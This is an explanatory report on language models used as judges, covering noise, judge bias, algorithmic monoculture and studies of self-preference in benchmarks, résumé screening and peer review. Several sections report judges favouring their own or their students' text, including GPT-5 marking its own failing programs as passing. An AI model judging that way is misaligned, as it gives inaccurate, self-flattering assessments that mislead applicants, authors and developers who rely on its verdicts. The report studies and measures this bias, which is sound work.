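# Bias in language models that judge language-model output, and the risk of uniform outcomes

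## What LLM judges do, and why uniform judging is a worry

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text on request, like the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to score, rank, accept or reject texts, such as other models' answers, students' essays, job applications or research papers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, named the practice and tested it systematically for the first time. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 pick the better of two chatbot answers and compared its picks with those of 58 human experts, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with an expert 85% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures fall to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for guessing.

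Any such figure depends on what the judge is compared against. Ground truth is the independent standard used to check a verdict, such as the known answer to an arithmetic problem or human labels for a travel blog post. When the standard comes from people, the reference pool is the group whose ratings the judge has to match. Here the pool was mostly graduate students, so the 85% measures GPT-4's agreement with that group.

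### Inputs, outputs and reward models

The input to a judge is ordinary text containing instructions, the one or two texts to be judged, often a rubric (a list of criteria, sometimes with points attached), and sometimes a reference answer. The judge returns a score, a label or a preference, usually with a written explanation.

An LLM judge can score one text alone (pointwise judging) or choose the better of two (pairwise judging). A typical pointwise prompt, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), asks for step-by-step reasoning and then a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The pairwise prompt of Zheng and colleagues, reprinted in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), tells the model to compare two assistants' answers, explain itself briefly and end with a code for its verdict. It also tells the model to ignore the order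 of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. Even so, when Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24%.

Pairwise judging picks up small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts. Ten essays make 45 pairs, and a thousand make nearly half a million. Pointwise judging scales better, but its scores probably shift more when the judge model changes. Giving the judge a reference answer can matter more than the choice between these methods. On maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, including on problems it could solve when asked separately. That fell to 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had written beforehand, without seeing the answers it was judging.

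A reward model does a similar job by other means. It is a model that developers have trained on preference data to give a text a score, which they then use to train other models. In the usual design, which *RRC* (2026) describes, they take an existing language model and add a final layer that turns its internal representation of a question and an answer into one number, r. The training data are pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer, and the training rests on the Bradley–Terry formula:

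P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the network until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. A reward model therefore gets its standards from its preference data, while an LLM judge gets them from a prompt and its earlier training. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that prompting avoids the data and computing power needed for training, but that a reward model with enough examples from the right field can be more accurate and cheaper to run. The two categories overlap, since some newer reward models write out an analysis and a verdict in words.

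### Where people use them

LLM judges were first used in benchmarks, where developers have them score chatbots' open-ended answers to see which chatbot does better. Public leaderboards publish the results. Judges also help make training data. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) cites AlpacaFarm, a project that simulated training from human feedback with an LLM judge in place of the humans. A biased judge on a leaderboard only misreports a model's quality, but when a judge helps make training data, its bias can pass into the next model.

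In education, the research project *RealMath-Eval* (2026) has models mark a single student's solution against a rubric and a reference answer, with partial credit for intermediate steps. The Texas Education Agency has used "automated scoring engines" for most essays in its state tests since December 2023, according to The Austin Chronicle's *making the grade*, though a scoring engine is not necessarily an LLM. In hiring, The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) attributes the rejection of the vast majority of applications to AI filtering, but that label can also cover older screening software.

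Better figures are available for peer review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence gave each of 22,977 papers a clearly labelled AI review. One system wrote all the reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar a paper. The reviews did not include scores or replace any human reviewers. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and chairs who answered a survey said the AI review had changed their evaluation.

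Unofficial use is harder to see. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed reviewers after they had reviewed for ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and reported the results in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. Of the reviewers under a complete ban, 22.5% admitted to using an LLM. Of those allowed to use one for understanding papers and polishing prose, 36.5% admitted to at least one forbidden use, such as asking a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Random assignment to one policy or the other barely changed the acceptance rate (27.0% against 26.5%). Because so many reviewers broke the rules under both policies, that comparison is weak evidence of how LLM use itself affects decisions.

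### Noise and bias

Random error, or noise, is the variation in a judge's verdicts when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Systematic bias is a consistent lean in one direction. Averaging more verdicts from the same judge reduces noise but not bias.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of answers, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's own majority verdict. The pairs were hard to judge because both answers were usually good. The order of the answers also varied from trial to trial, so some of the flipping is probably order bias rather than chance. On average, eleven repeats were enough for the majority to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability. But a majority vote over repeats only identifies the verdict that judge tends to give, which may be wrong.

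Some biases of LLM judges are well known, such as a preference for padded answers. Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained a list and padded them by restating every item in other words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version for 91% of the answers, and GPT-4 did so for 9%. Another bias is self-preference, in which a judge favours its own text over equally good text by others. The same team saw hints of it in GPT-4 and Claude-v1 but could not establish whether it was real. Affinity bias is broader and includes favouring models whose answers resemble the judge's own more than their quality warrants.

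How large is bias next to noise? On *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for language models in the German public sector, one judge's scores for the same sample varied over ten runs with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Across three different judges the standard deviation was between 0.10 and 0.22. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, derived a formula for the general case. Suppose a benchmark has n questions, a model answers each one m times, and K judges from a panel of T score every answer. The variance of the final average is then

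s²/n + g²/(nm) + e²/(nmK) + (b²/K) × (T − K)/(T − 1)

where s² stands for differences between questions, g² for randomness in the model's answers, e² for leftover noise and b² for how far the judges' habitual strictness or leniency spreads around the panel's average. The first three terms shrink as n grows. The last contains no n at all.

In their estimates for GPT-5.2, one of the models under test, the noise terms add up to about 0.016 and the judge term is 0.339 when one judge scores one answer to each of 80 questions. Ten times as many questions would cut the noise to 0.0016 but leave the judge term unchanged. Three different models came first depending on which of the five judges did the scoring. Using the whole panel reduces the judge term to zero, but only because the formula measures each judge against the panel's average, so a fault common to all five doesn't affect the term.

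### One grader, ten readings

An invented example shows why faults that judges share deserve separate attention. A hundred students each write an essay that deserves to pass, and each essay is read ten times. In one school, ten human graders each read every essay. Each grader has a quirk, such as disliking an anecdote in the first paragraph or marking down long sentences, and wrongly fails ten essays because of it. The quirks affect different essays, so if no essay is failed twice, every student gets one undeserved fail and nine passes.

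In a second school, one model does all ten readings of each essay. It wrongly fails essays that open with an anecdote, so the ten students who wrote one fail every time, and the other ninety never do. Both schools have issued 100 wrong verdicts out of 1,000, so checking average accuracy would not reveal the difference between them. Taking a majority vote of the ten readings would correct every error in the first school, but the ten students in the second would still fail.

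The gap widens with scale. If each human reader wrongly fails one deserving essay in ten, and the errors fall independently, the share of essays that fail all of k readings is 0.1 to the power k. For the repeated model it stays at one in ten. Among a million deserving essays, the number that fail every reading would be:

| Readings per essay | Independent graders | One model, repeated |
|---|---|---|
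| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 100,000 |

With a single reading, neither of the two is better. One becomes better only when there are second opinions, which are useful only if they can differ from the first.

The middle column is a null model, a baseline that assumes judges behave independently, which researchers use to measure excess agreement. Correlated errors are mistakes that two or more evaluators make on the same items more often than such a baseline predicts. The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges who would provide as much information as a panel of correlated ones. It is one for the ten readings in the second school. Real panels lie somewhere between the columns, because people share prejudices too, and two different models may or may not make errors on the same essays. Researchers can measure how much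 these errors overlap.

### Monoculture and the people it rejects

The argument about shared evaluators predates LLM judging. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) define algorithmic monoculture as a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In a polyculture, each uses a different one. The terms come from farming, where a single disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field holds the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan were mainly concerned with the overall quality of decisions, but they also noted a common worry that individuals might be "locked out of the market" when the one algorithm scores them badly.

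In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) gave the name "outcome homogenisation" to the pattern in which the same people or groups get the same result, usually a bad one, from every decision-maker. The extreme case for a single person is systemic exclusion, in which every decision-maker in a market rejects them. The paper also extends "monoculture" to systems that are merely similar because they share training data or an underlying model. It grants that human recruiters often agreed with one another before hiring software existed. But human bias is uneven: in one study it cites, 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant whom one firm turned away unfairly had some chance at the next. A common vendor can remove that chance. The paper gives the example of HireVue, a hiring-software company that counted 700 firms as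 customers, including over 30% of the Fortune 100.

Both papers address résumé screeners and credit scores. LLM judges fit the extended definition better than the original one, because two employers can write quite different rubrics and still send them to the same model. How much the rubric and the model each determine who gets rejected is an empirical question.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question whether exclusion rises under monoculture. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. The first firm's runner-up may well be the second firm's top remaining choice. Hedden and Raghavan agree that a candidate has better prospects under polyculture when everyone above a set score succeeds, but in hiring this amounts to assuming extra jobs. An exam with a pass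 mark has no cap on the number of passes, so the essay example applies more easily to grading than to the job market.

### Uniform decisions and uniform text

Writers on AI also use "homogenisation" to mean that people who work with AI may come to think and write alike, as when Kim and colleagues mention research on "greater homogeneity in ideas and outputs". Kleinberg and Raghavan begin with a related complaint, that recommendation algorithms lead more and more people to the same songs and films, before they turn to loans and jobs. Outcome homogenisation concerns what happens to people, and it can occur even when the texts being judged differ. Ten employers with one screening model may all reject the same applicant, even if the applicants' letters have nothing in common. Conversely, a class that polishes its essays with one chatbot may hand in nearly identical prose and still get ten different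 marks from ten teachers. Evidence that models' prose is converging therefore doesn't show whether judges reject the same people.

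## How judges come to favour their own text, and how much they do

Zheng and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-4 favoured its own answers or just wrote better ones. The difference matters most when many people use the same judge. If that judge favours its own text, anyone who submits text it wrote has an advantage wherever the judge is used. Later studies have looked for this advantage in résumés and research papers. Two explanations of self-preference were published in 2024, but better controls have since removed most of the effect, though not all of it.

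### Recognition or familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, linked self-preference to self-recognition, a model's ability to pick out its own text when asked. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 summarise news articles. They then had each model compare its summaries with those of the other two models and of human writers, asking in separate prompts which summary was better and which the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own work with 73.5% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. When two of the models judged the same pairs, the shares of the vote they gave themselves added up to more than 100%, so at least one of them favoured its own work.

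Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After training on 500 examples, both models were more than 90% accurate, and self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition. Models trained on unrelated properties of the summaries, such as length or vowel count, followed the same trend. The team took this as evidence that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledged that a correlation can't prove it.

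Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offered an explanation that needs no recognition. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. Its perplexity on a text of n tokens is

exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(token))

If a model gave every token in a text a probability of one in four, the text's perplexity would be 4. Low perplexity means that the text is close to what the model would have produced itself, so a model's own output tends to have low perplexity for that model. The judge may therefore favour familiar text in general, and its own text only because it is familiar.

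To test this, Wataoka and colleagues took pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, and grouped them by the difference in perplexity. Four of the six models they could test favoured the lower-perplexity answer more than people did, and about as strongly when neither answer was their own. But they could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which favoured its own answers the most of the eight judges in the study.

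One way to separate the explanations is to compare the judge's own text with another model's text that the judge finds just as predictable. If only familiarity matters, the judge should favour both equally, which is roughly what the Chatbot Arena comparison found. Another way is to keep the text the same and change who the prompt says wrote it. The new label doesn't make the text more familiar, so a shift in the verdict would have to come from the attribution. Panickssery and colleagues also tried this, and on one of their two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary the prompt labelled as theirs. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other set, or for Llama 2.

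Later evidence is also mixed. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that self-preference was associated more with recognition and answer length than with perplexity.

### Why a self-win rate proves little

Both explanations assume that there is a bias, but bias is hard to measure. A judge that votes for its own answer in 70% of comparisons may be biased, or its answers may be better 70% of the time. Wataoka and colleagues therefore used people's votes as the standard. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the rival's. The difference, 0.52, is their measure of bias. However, people preferred the rival's answer in only 278 of the 2,238 pairs, and the answers in those pairs may have been closer in quality, which would make any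 judge get them wrong more often.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, replaced the human votes with "gold judgments", the combined verdicts of three strong models that were not under test. Their DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judges give them. Qwen2.5-72B, a large model from Alibaba, awarded itself 52.3% of its comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B. The gold judges awarded it 54.5%, so if anything Qwen underrated itself. Without the gold judgments, comparing Qwen's figure with the 50.0% that Llama awarded it might have suggested a small bias in its own favour.

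The reasoning behind the score uses the same logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), as the Bradley–Terry formula for reward models. If δ is the real difference in quality between two answers and b is the judge's bonus for its own, then

DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

A bonus of 0.4 raises the win rate from 50% to about 60% when the answers are equally good. When the judge's answer is two points better, the same bonus raises it only from 88% to about 92%. The DBG score therefore depends on how close the answers are in quality as well as on the size of the bonus. It also depends on the gold judges, whose verdicts matched human annotators' verdicts in 74 of 100 comparisons.

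By this measure, small judges were very biased and large ones hardly at all. A Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) had a DBG score of 41.7 percentage points, and one with 14 billion had a score of 2.1. Chen and colleagues recommended larger judges for this reason. However, a judge that decided by tossing a coin would pick its own answers in half of all comparisons. If those answers deserved to win only 8% of the time, its DBG score would be 42 points, even though it favoured nothing. Subtracting the gold win rate corrects for the quality of the answers but not for the unreliability of the judge.

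### A control for unreliable judges

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this problem. They begin by splitting a judge's bias into two parts, using four quantities:

- s is the probability that the judge votes for its own answer in a particular comparison.
- Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is the better one.
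- LSP, or legitimate self-preference, is the average of s over the comparisons where its answer is better.
- ILSP, or illegitimate self-preference, is the average of s over the comparisons where its answer is worse.

Bias is the average of s over all comparisons, minus Acc. Since the average of s equals Acc·LSP + (1 − Acc)·ILSP, subtracting Acc and regrouping gives

Bias = (1 − Acc)·ILSP − Acc·(1 − LSP)

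The term before the minus sign is the share of comparisons in which the judge votes for its own answer when it is worse, and the term after it is the share in which the judge votes against its own answer when it is better. Suppose a judge's answer is better in 60% of comparisons (Acc = 0.6), and the judge votes for it 80% of the time when it is better (LSP = 0.8) and 40% of the time when it is worse (ILSP = 0.4). The first term is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the second is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the bias is 0.04. The judge votes for itself in 64% of comparisons, although its answer is better in only 60%. The bias is small because the two kinds of error largely cancel.

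Favouritism would show up in ILSP, but so would plain error. A judge that got a maths problem wrong may also be unable to see which of two answers is right, and it will then vote for the wrong one fairly often whoever wrote it. The control consists of swapping the author. For every comparison the judge's answer should lose, the researchers look for another model whose answer should also lose to the same rival. They put that answer in place of the judge's own and ask the judge to vote again. The measure of self-preference is the difference

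s(own worse answer) − s(another model's worse answer)

averaged over all such comparisons. If the judge in the example votes for its own worse answers with probability 0.40 and for other models' worse answers with probability 0.36, only 0.04 of the 0.40 has anything to do with authorship.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this to four earlier studies, covering 37,448 evaluation pairs. They reran Panickssery and colleagues' study of news summaries, Chen and colleagues' study of open-ended tasks, a study of maths, coding and multiple-choice questions, and one on disguising authorship. On average, evaluator uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the findings remained statistically significant, and 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own text.

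The average covers very different cases, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests.

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | News summaries (XSUM) | 50.0% | −19.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 35.5% | 0.3 |
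| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Maths | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Coding | 25.8% | 10.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 22.9 |

The result that started this line of research did not hold up. On news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own worse summaries less often than for other models' worse summaries. The true differences may be smaller than those measured, though. The summaries that replaced GPT-4's in the comparison came from newer models such as Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3, and they could have been better than GPT-4's even though they lost to the same rival.

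A real bias remains mainly in larger models. The Qwen2.5 models with 14 billion parameters or more still show an excess of 13 to 19 points on MMLU, and Llama-3.3-70B still shows one on MMLU and coding but not on maths. Some of these figures are based on few questions because strong models give few wrong answers. There were 58 questions for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU and 20 for Qwen2.5-72B on maths.

The control also reverses what Chen and colleagues had concluded about size. With the same tasks and rival, the Qwen model with half a billion parameters has an excess of −0.2 points, so its DBG score of 41.7 probably reflected nearly random choices. The 14-billion model has an excess of 9.2 points and the 32-billion model 11.9. Larger judges are usually more accurate overall, but when their own answer is the worse one, more of their error comes from favouritism.

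The control has a possible weakness, because a judge might favour its own wrong answer over a different wrong answer that it would not have reached itself. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by keeping only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. They also tried using only models of similar overall ability. Both versions gave noisier but consistent results. The findings for maths, coding and multiple choice are more reliable than those for open-ended tasks, where the standard comes from other models that may share a blind spot. Asking the judge to reason step by step before voting had looked promising as a remedy in earlier work, but under the control it gave inconsistent results and tended to increase the bias of the Qwen models.

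### What other tests find in newer judges

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoided the problem of wrong answers by comparing answers of nearly equal quality. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 other models' answers to 100 questions, then paired answers that scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. A judge's vote counted only if it chose the same answer whichever was shown first. The researchers subtracted a baseline for each judge, which was how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own.

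Eight of the models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three came out near zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against 42%. The baseline comes from the same judge's votes on other models' text, so it can't be used to tell whether LongCat's answers had a style that most judges would like. But a spread from +0.31 to −0.23 makes it unlikely that judges in general favour themselves. Having the judge choose a winner on each of relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then counting the five choices, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average in the models where it was large.

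Pombal and colleagues tested judges that work through a rubric of yes-or-no criteria. In one experiment, each criterion was whether a computer program would pass a particular test, so running the program showed whether the judge was right. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. Some of this gap may arise because a strong programmer's mistakes are harder to spot. Within groups of programs of similar difficulty, the ratio was lower but still between 7 and 15, except in the easiest group, where it was zero.

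The ratio is striking, but it compares two small error rates, because 97% of GPT-5's verdicts in the experiment were correct. Difficulty is also averaged over twelve judges, so grouping by it would not catch a misunderstanding peculiar to GPT-5, which could both put a bug in its program and keep it from noticing the bug later. A closer test would replace GPT-5's failed program with another model's failed program for the same problem, as Roytburg and colleagues do.

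The figures were smaller with rubrics for medical advice. Measured against a panel of five models, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points out of 100, enough to change the order of closely ranked models on a leaderboard. Google's small Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by nearly 11 points. Two Llama 4 models were less likely to overrate their own answers than those of unrelated models.

Models also show self-preference when they judge image captions. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and score the captions. After adjustment for each judge's strictness and for how well each model's captions did overall, all 12 models rated their own captions higher than the other judges tended to. Because the adjusted scores are relative, they show the direction of the bias but not its size in points.

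### Telling a judge whose text it is reading

In all these experiments the judge had only the text to go on. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, instead changed only the author's label. To remove differences in writing style, they had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 sentences from the same list of 200 ready-made ones describing a story's events, characters, setting or style. The judges then scored these selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

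Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. The largest gap was 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluding two judges whose scores barely varied, the researchers found an average advantage of 0.003 points.

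Chae and colleagues see this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because each model has a consistent pattern of choices and should find its own selections the most familiar. The argument is not very strong, because all the sentences came from the same list and the researchers shuffled their order. A judge's own selection may therefore have been hardly more predictable, as text, than any other.

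Each judge rescored 40 pairs of selections to which it had earlier given nearly equal scores. The prompt labelled selections as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of these labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher, while the true author made no measurable difference. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

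The team repeated the experiment with research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. An "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale and the novelty score by slightly more, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

Familiarity can't explain any of this, because the text under the two labels was identical. The result gives some support to the idea behind the recognition hypothesis, that telling a judge it wrote a text can change its verdict. It does not show that judges recognise their own text in normal use, when there is no label. The effect matters most for systems that tell a model it is reviewing its own draft.

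### Favouring a model trained on the judge's output

Developers often train a new model on answers written by a stronger one, and may then use the stronger model to judge the new one. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave that name to the bias this can cause, in which a judge favours a "student" model trained on the judge's outputs or on those of a closely related model. Leaving the judge's own answers out of a benchmark does not solve the problem, because the student's answers remain.

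In their main experiment GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers, had the copies compete in pairs on two benchmarks, and let both teachers judge each contest. For each student they calculated

(win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) / average win rate from both teachers

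and averaged the result over the two students. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other teacher gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. These are the averages over the two benchmarks:

| The two teachers, also the judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

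Both teachers judge the same texts, so a difference in quality between the students can't by itself produce a high score, although a difference in the teachers' reliability could. The score also doesn't show which teacher judges more accurately. Every high score involves Gemini, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 hardly differed in their verdicts on each other's students. Leakage may therefore depend on how much the two teachers' preferences differed to begin with.

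Further tests used the contest between GPT-4o's and Gemini's Mistral students. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two other models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% when the judges came from an older series. It was 5.2% when the teachers only indicated which of two answers was better, instead of writing answers for the student to imitate. Mixing the teacher's answers with other data reduced the effect in proportion, with no threshold below which it disappeared. Since most developers don't publish their training data, someone choosing a judge usually can't tell whether any of the models it will score are its students.

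The judges were poor at identifying their students' text, with accuracies between 30% and 53%. But a simple classifier could tell the three students' answers apart 82.4% of the time, so the teachers had left detectable traces. This indirect self-preference seems to occur without recognition, which fits the familiarity explanation better. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to neutralise their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralising their formatting cut it to 9.8%. The reductions for Llama and Gemini were smaller, from 18.8% to about 14.5%.

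### Disguising the author

If judges favour text they recognise, disguising it should reduce the bias. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tests this on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each judge saw its own wrong answer next to another model's right one, both with a short justification. Judges were more likely to vote for their own wrong answer if they identified it as theirs when asked separately (a correlation of 0.63). The researchers then had a third model replace just two words in the judge's justification with synonyms.

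This small change made the judges more accurate. Mistral-Small-24B chose the right answer 33.5% of the time, up from 26.8%, and Kimi K2 did so 32.2% of the time, up from 28.8%. To check whether the synonyms had made the justification worse, Mahbub and Feng also showed the altered text to judges that had not written it, and those judges' votes changed much less. Thirty human annotators compared 500 answers before and after the change and found no difference in quality.

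A more thorough disguise, in which the judge itself paraphrased the rival's answer so that both texts were in its own style, made it vote for its own wrong answer more often than before. With no difference in style to go by, the judges seem to have gone by content and chosen the conclusion they had reached themselves. Mahbub and Feng conclude that eliminating self-preference completely is implausible, since a judge can't decide which answer is right without relying on what it takes to be true.

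The control by Roytburg and colleagues leaves less self-preference to correct. On the same reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B had voted for its own worse answers 30.0% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 33.5%, but both voted for other models' worse answers even more often, by 6.5 and 7.6 points respectively. Of the three judges in the rerun, only the larger Llama-4-Scout still favoured itself. It had voted for its own worse answers 35.3% of the time, and its bias after the control was 6.5 points. The rerun did not include DeepSeek-V3 as a judge, although Mahbub and Feng had found a strong self-preference in it.

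Some of the gains from swapping synonyms are therefore hard to attribute to reduced self-preference. Across all questions where exactly one answer was right, including those where the judge's own answer was right, accuracy improved most for Llama-3.1-8B, by 5.35 points, although according to the control this model had no self-preference to remove. DeepSeek-V3 became 2.8 points less accurate.

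## When LLMs both write and judge: résumés, research papers and product descriptions

In most of the tests so far, a judge compared its own text with another model's. Outside benchmarks, the competing text is often written by a person without help. An applicant may use ChatGPT to draft a résumé for an employer who screens applications with the same model, and authors and reviewers can do the same with research papers. In experiments on such cases, LLM judges strongly prefer LLM-written text. But data from real conferences, where both authors and reviewers use LLMs, show little sign of this preference.

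### Résumés

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before LLMs came into wide use. They removed the opening summary from each résumé, gave the rest to a model and had it write a new summary of 30 to 80 words. The same model then saw the two summaries, without the rest of the résumé, and chose the stronger one. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3-70B, Qwen 2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3. All nine date from 2023 or 2024 and are well behind the models available to employers by late 2026.

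The measure of bias is a difference between two probabilities:

P(judge picks the summary, given that it wrote it) − P(judge picks the summary, given that a person wrote it)

The judge has to pick one of the two summaries, so if it picks its own 90% of the time, it picks the human one 10% of the time, and its bias is the difference, 80%. Before any adjustment for quality, eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries, with a bias of 26% to 98%. After adjustment, the larger models had a bias of 67% to 82%, meaning they picked their own summary in about 83% to 91% of comparisons. News reports, including TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, have given the 67% to 82% range as how often models picked their own résumés, which understates the result. The abstract of an earlier version of the study, by Xu and colleagues, gave the range as 68% to 92%.

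The adjustment comes from a regression that predicts the judge's choice from measured differences between the two summaries, plus a constant β for the judge's own authorship. The bias is then

(exp(β) − 1) / (exp(β) + 1)

For GPT-4o, β is 2.305 and the bias is 82%. The measured differences include length, emotional tone, the use of pronouns and long words, and how closely the summary matches the rest of the résumé. Most of these describe style, and two summaries with similar style can still differ in how much information they give an employer. In one of the paper's examples, the applicant wrote that they wanted a customer-service job that would suit a "friendly and outgoing attitude". GPT-4o's summary of the same applicant includes a degree from Ohio State University, fluency in English and Twi, and experience as a teacher and nursing aide. A judge that sees only the two summaries has a good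 reason to prefer GPT-4o's.

Xu and colleagues also had 18 annotators compare summaries, three for each type of comparison. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 consistently chose their own summaries even when the annotators preferred the human-written one. But the annotators could open the full résumé and the models couldn't, so the annotators may have penalized an applicant less when a summary left out a degree.

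A further test deals with this problem better by having the models only polish the human summary, under instructions to add and remove nothing. The regression results imply that GPT-4o's bias fell from 82% to 49%, Qwen's from 78% to 47% and Llama 3.3's from 79% to 69%. Even at 49%, GPT-4o would pick the version it had polished about three times out of four. Some of that preference may be for clearer writing, which an employer could reasonably want too. But if the models followed their instructions, missing facts can't explain the preference.

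In all of these comparisons, the only LLM-written text the judge saw was its own. They therefore can't show whether GPT-4o favours GPT-4o's writing or LLM writing in general. Roytburg and colleagues' control, which replaces the judge's text with another model's, would have separated the two. The nearest thing in the résumé study is a set of contests between three of the models:

| Judge | Rival author | Bias before adjustment | Bias after adjustment |
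|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 | 69% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 28% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | 45% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −39% | −18% |
| Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o | 2% | −3% |
| Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-V3 | −7% | 2% |

Only DeepSeek consistently favoured its own summaries over those of other models. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, so an applicant facing a GPT-4o screener would have done better to write with DeepSeek. When Xu and colleagues used the human annotators' choices as the standard instead of the regression, no model had a statistically significant bias towards its own summaries over another model's.

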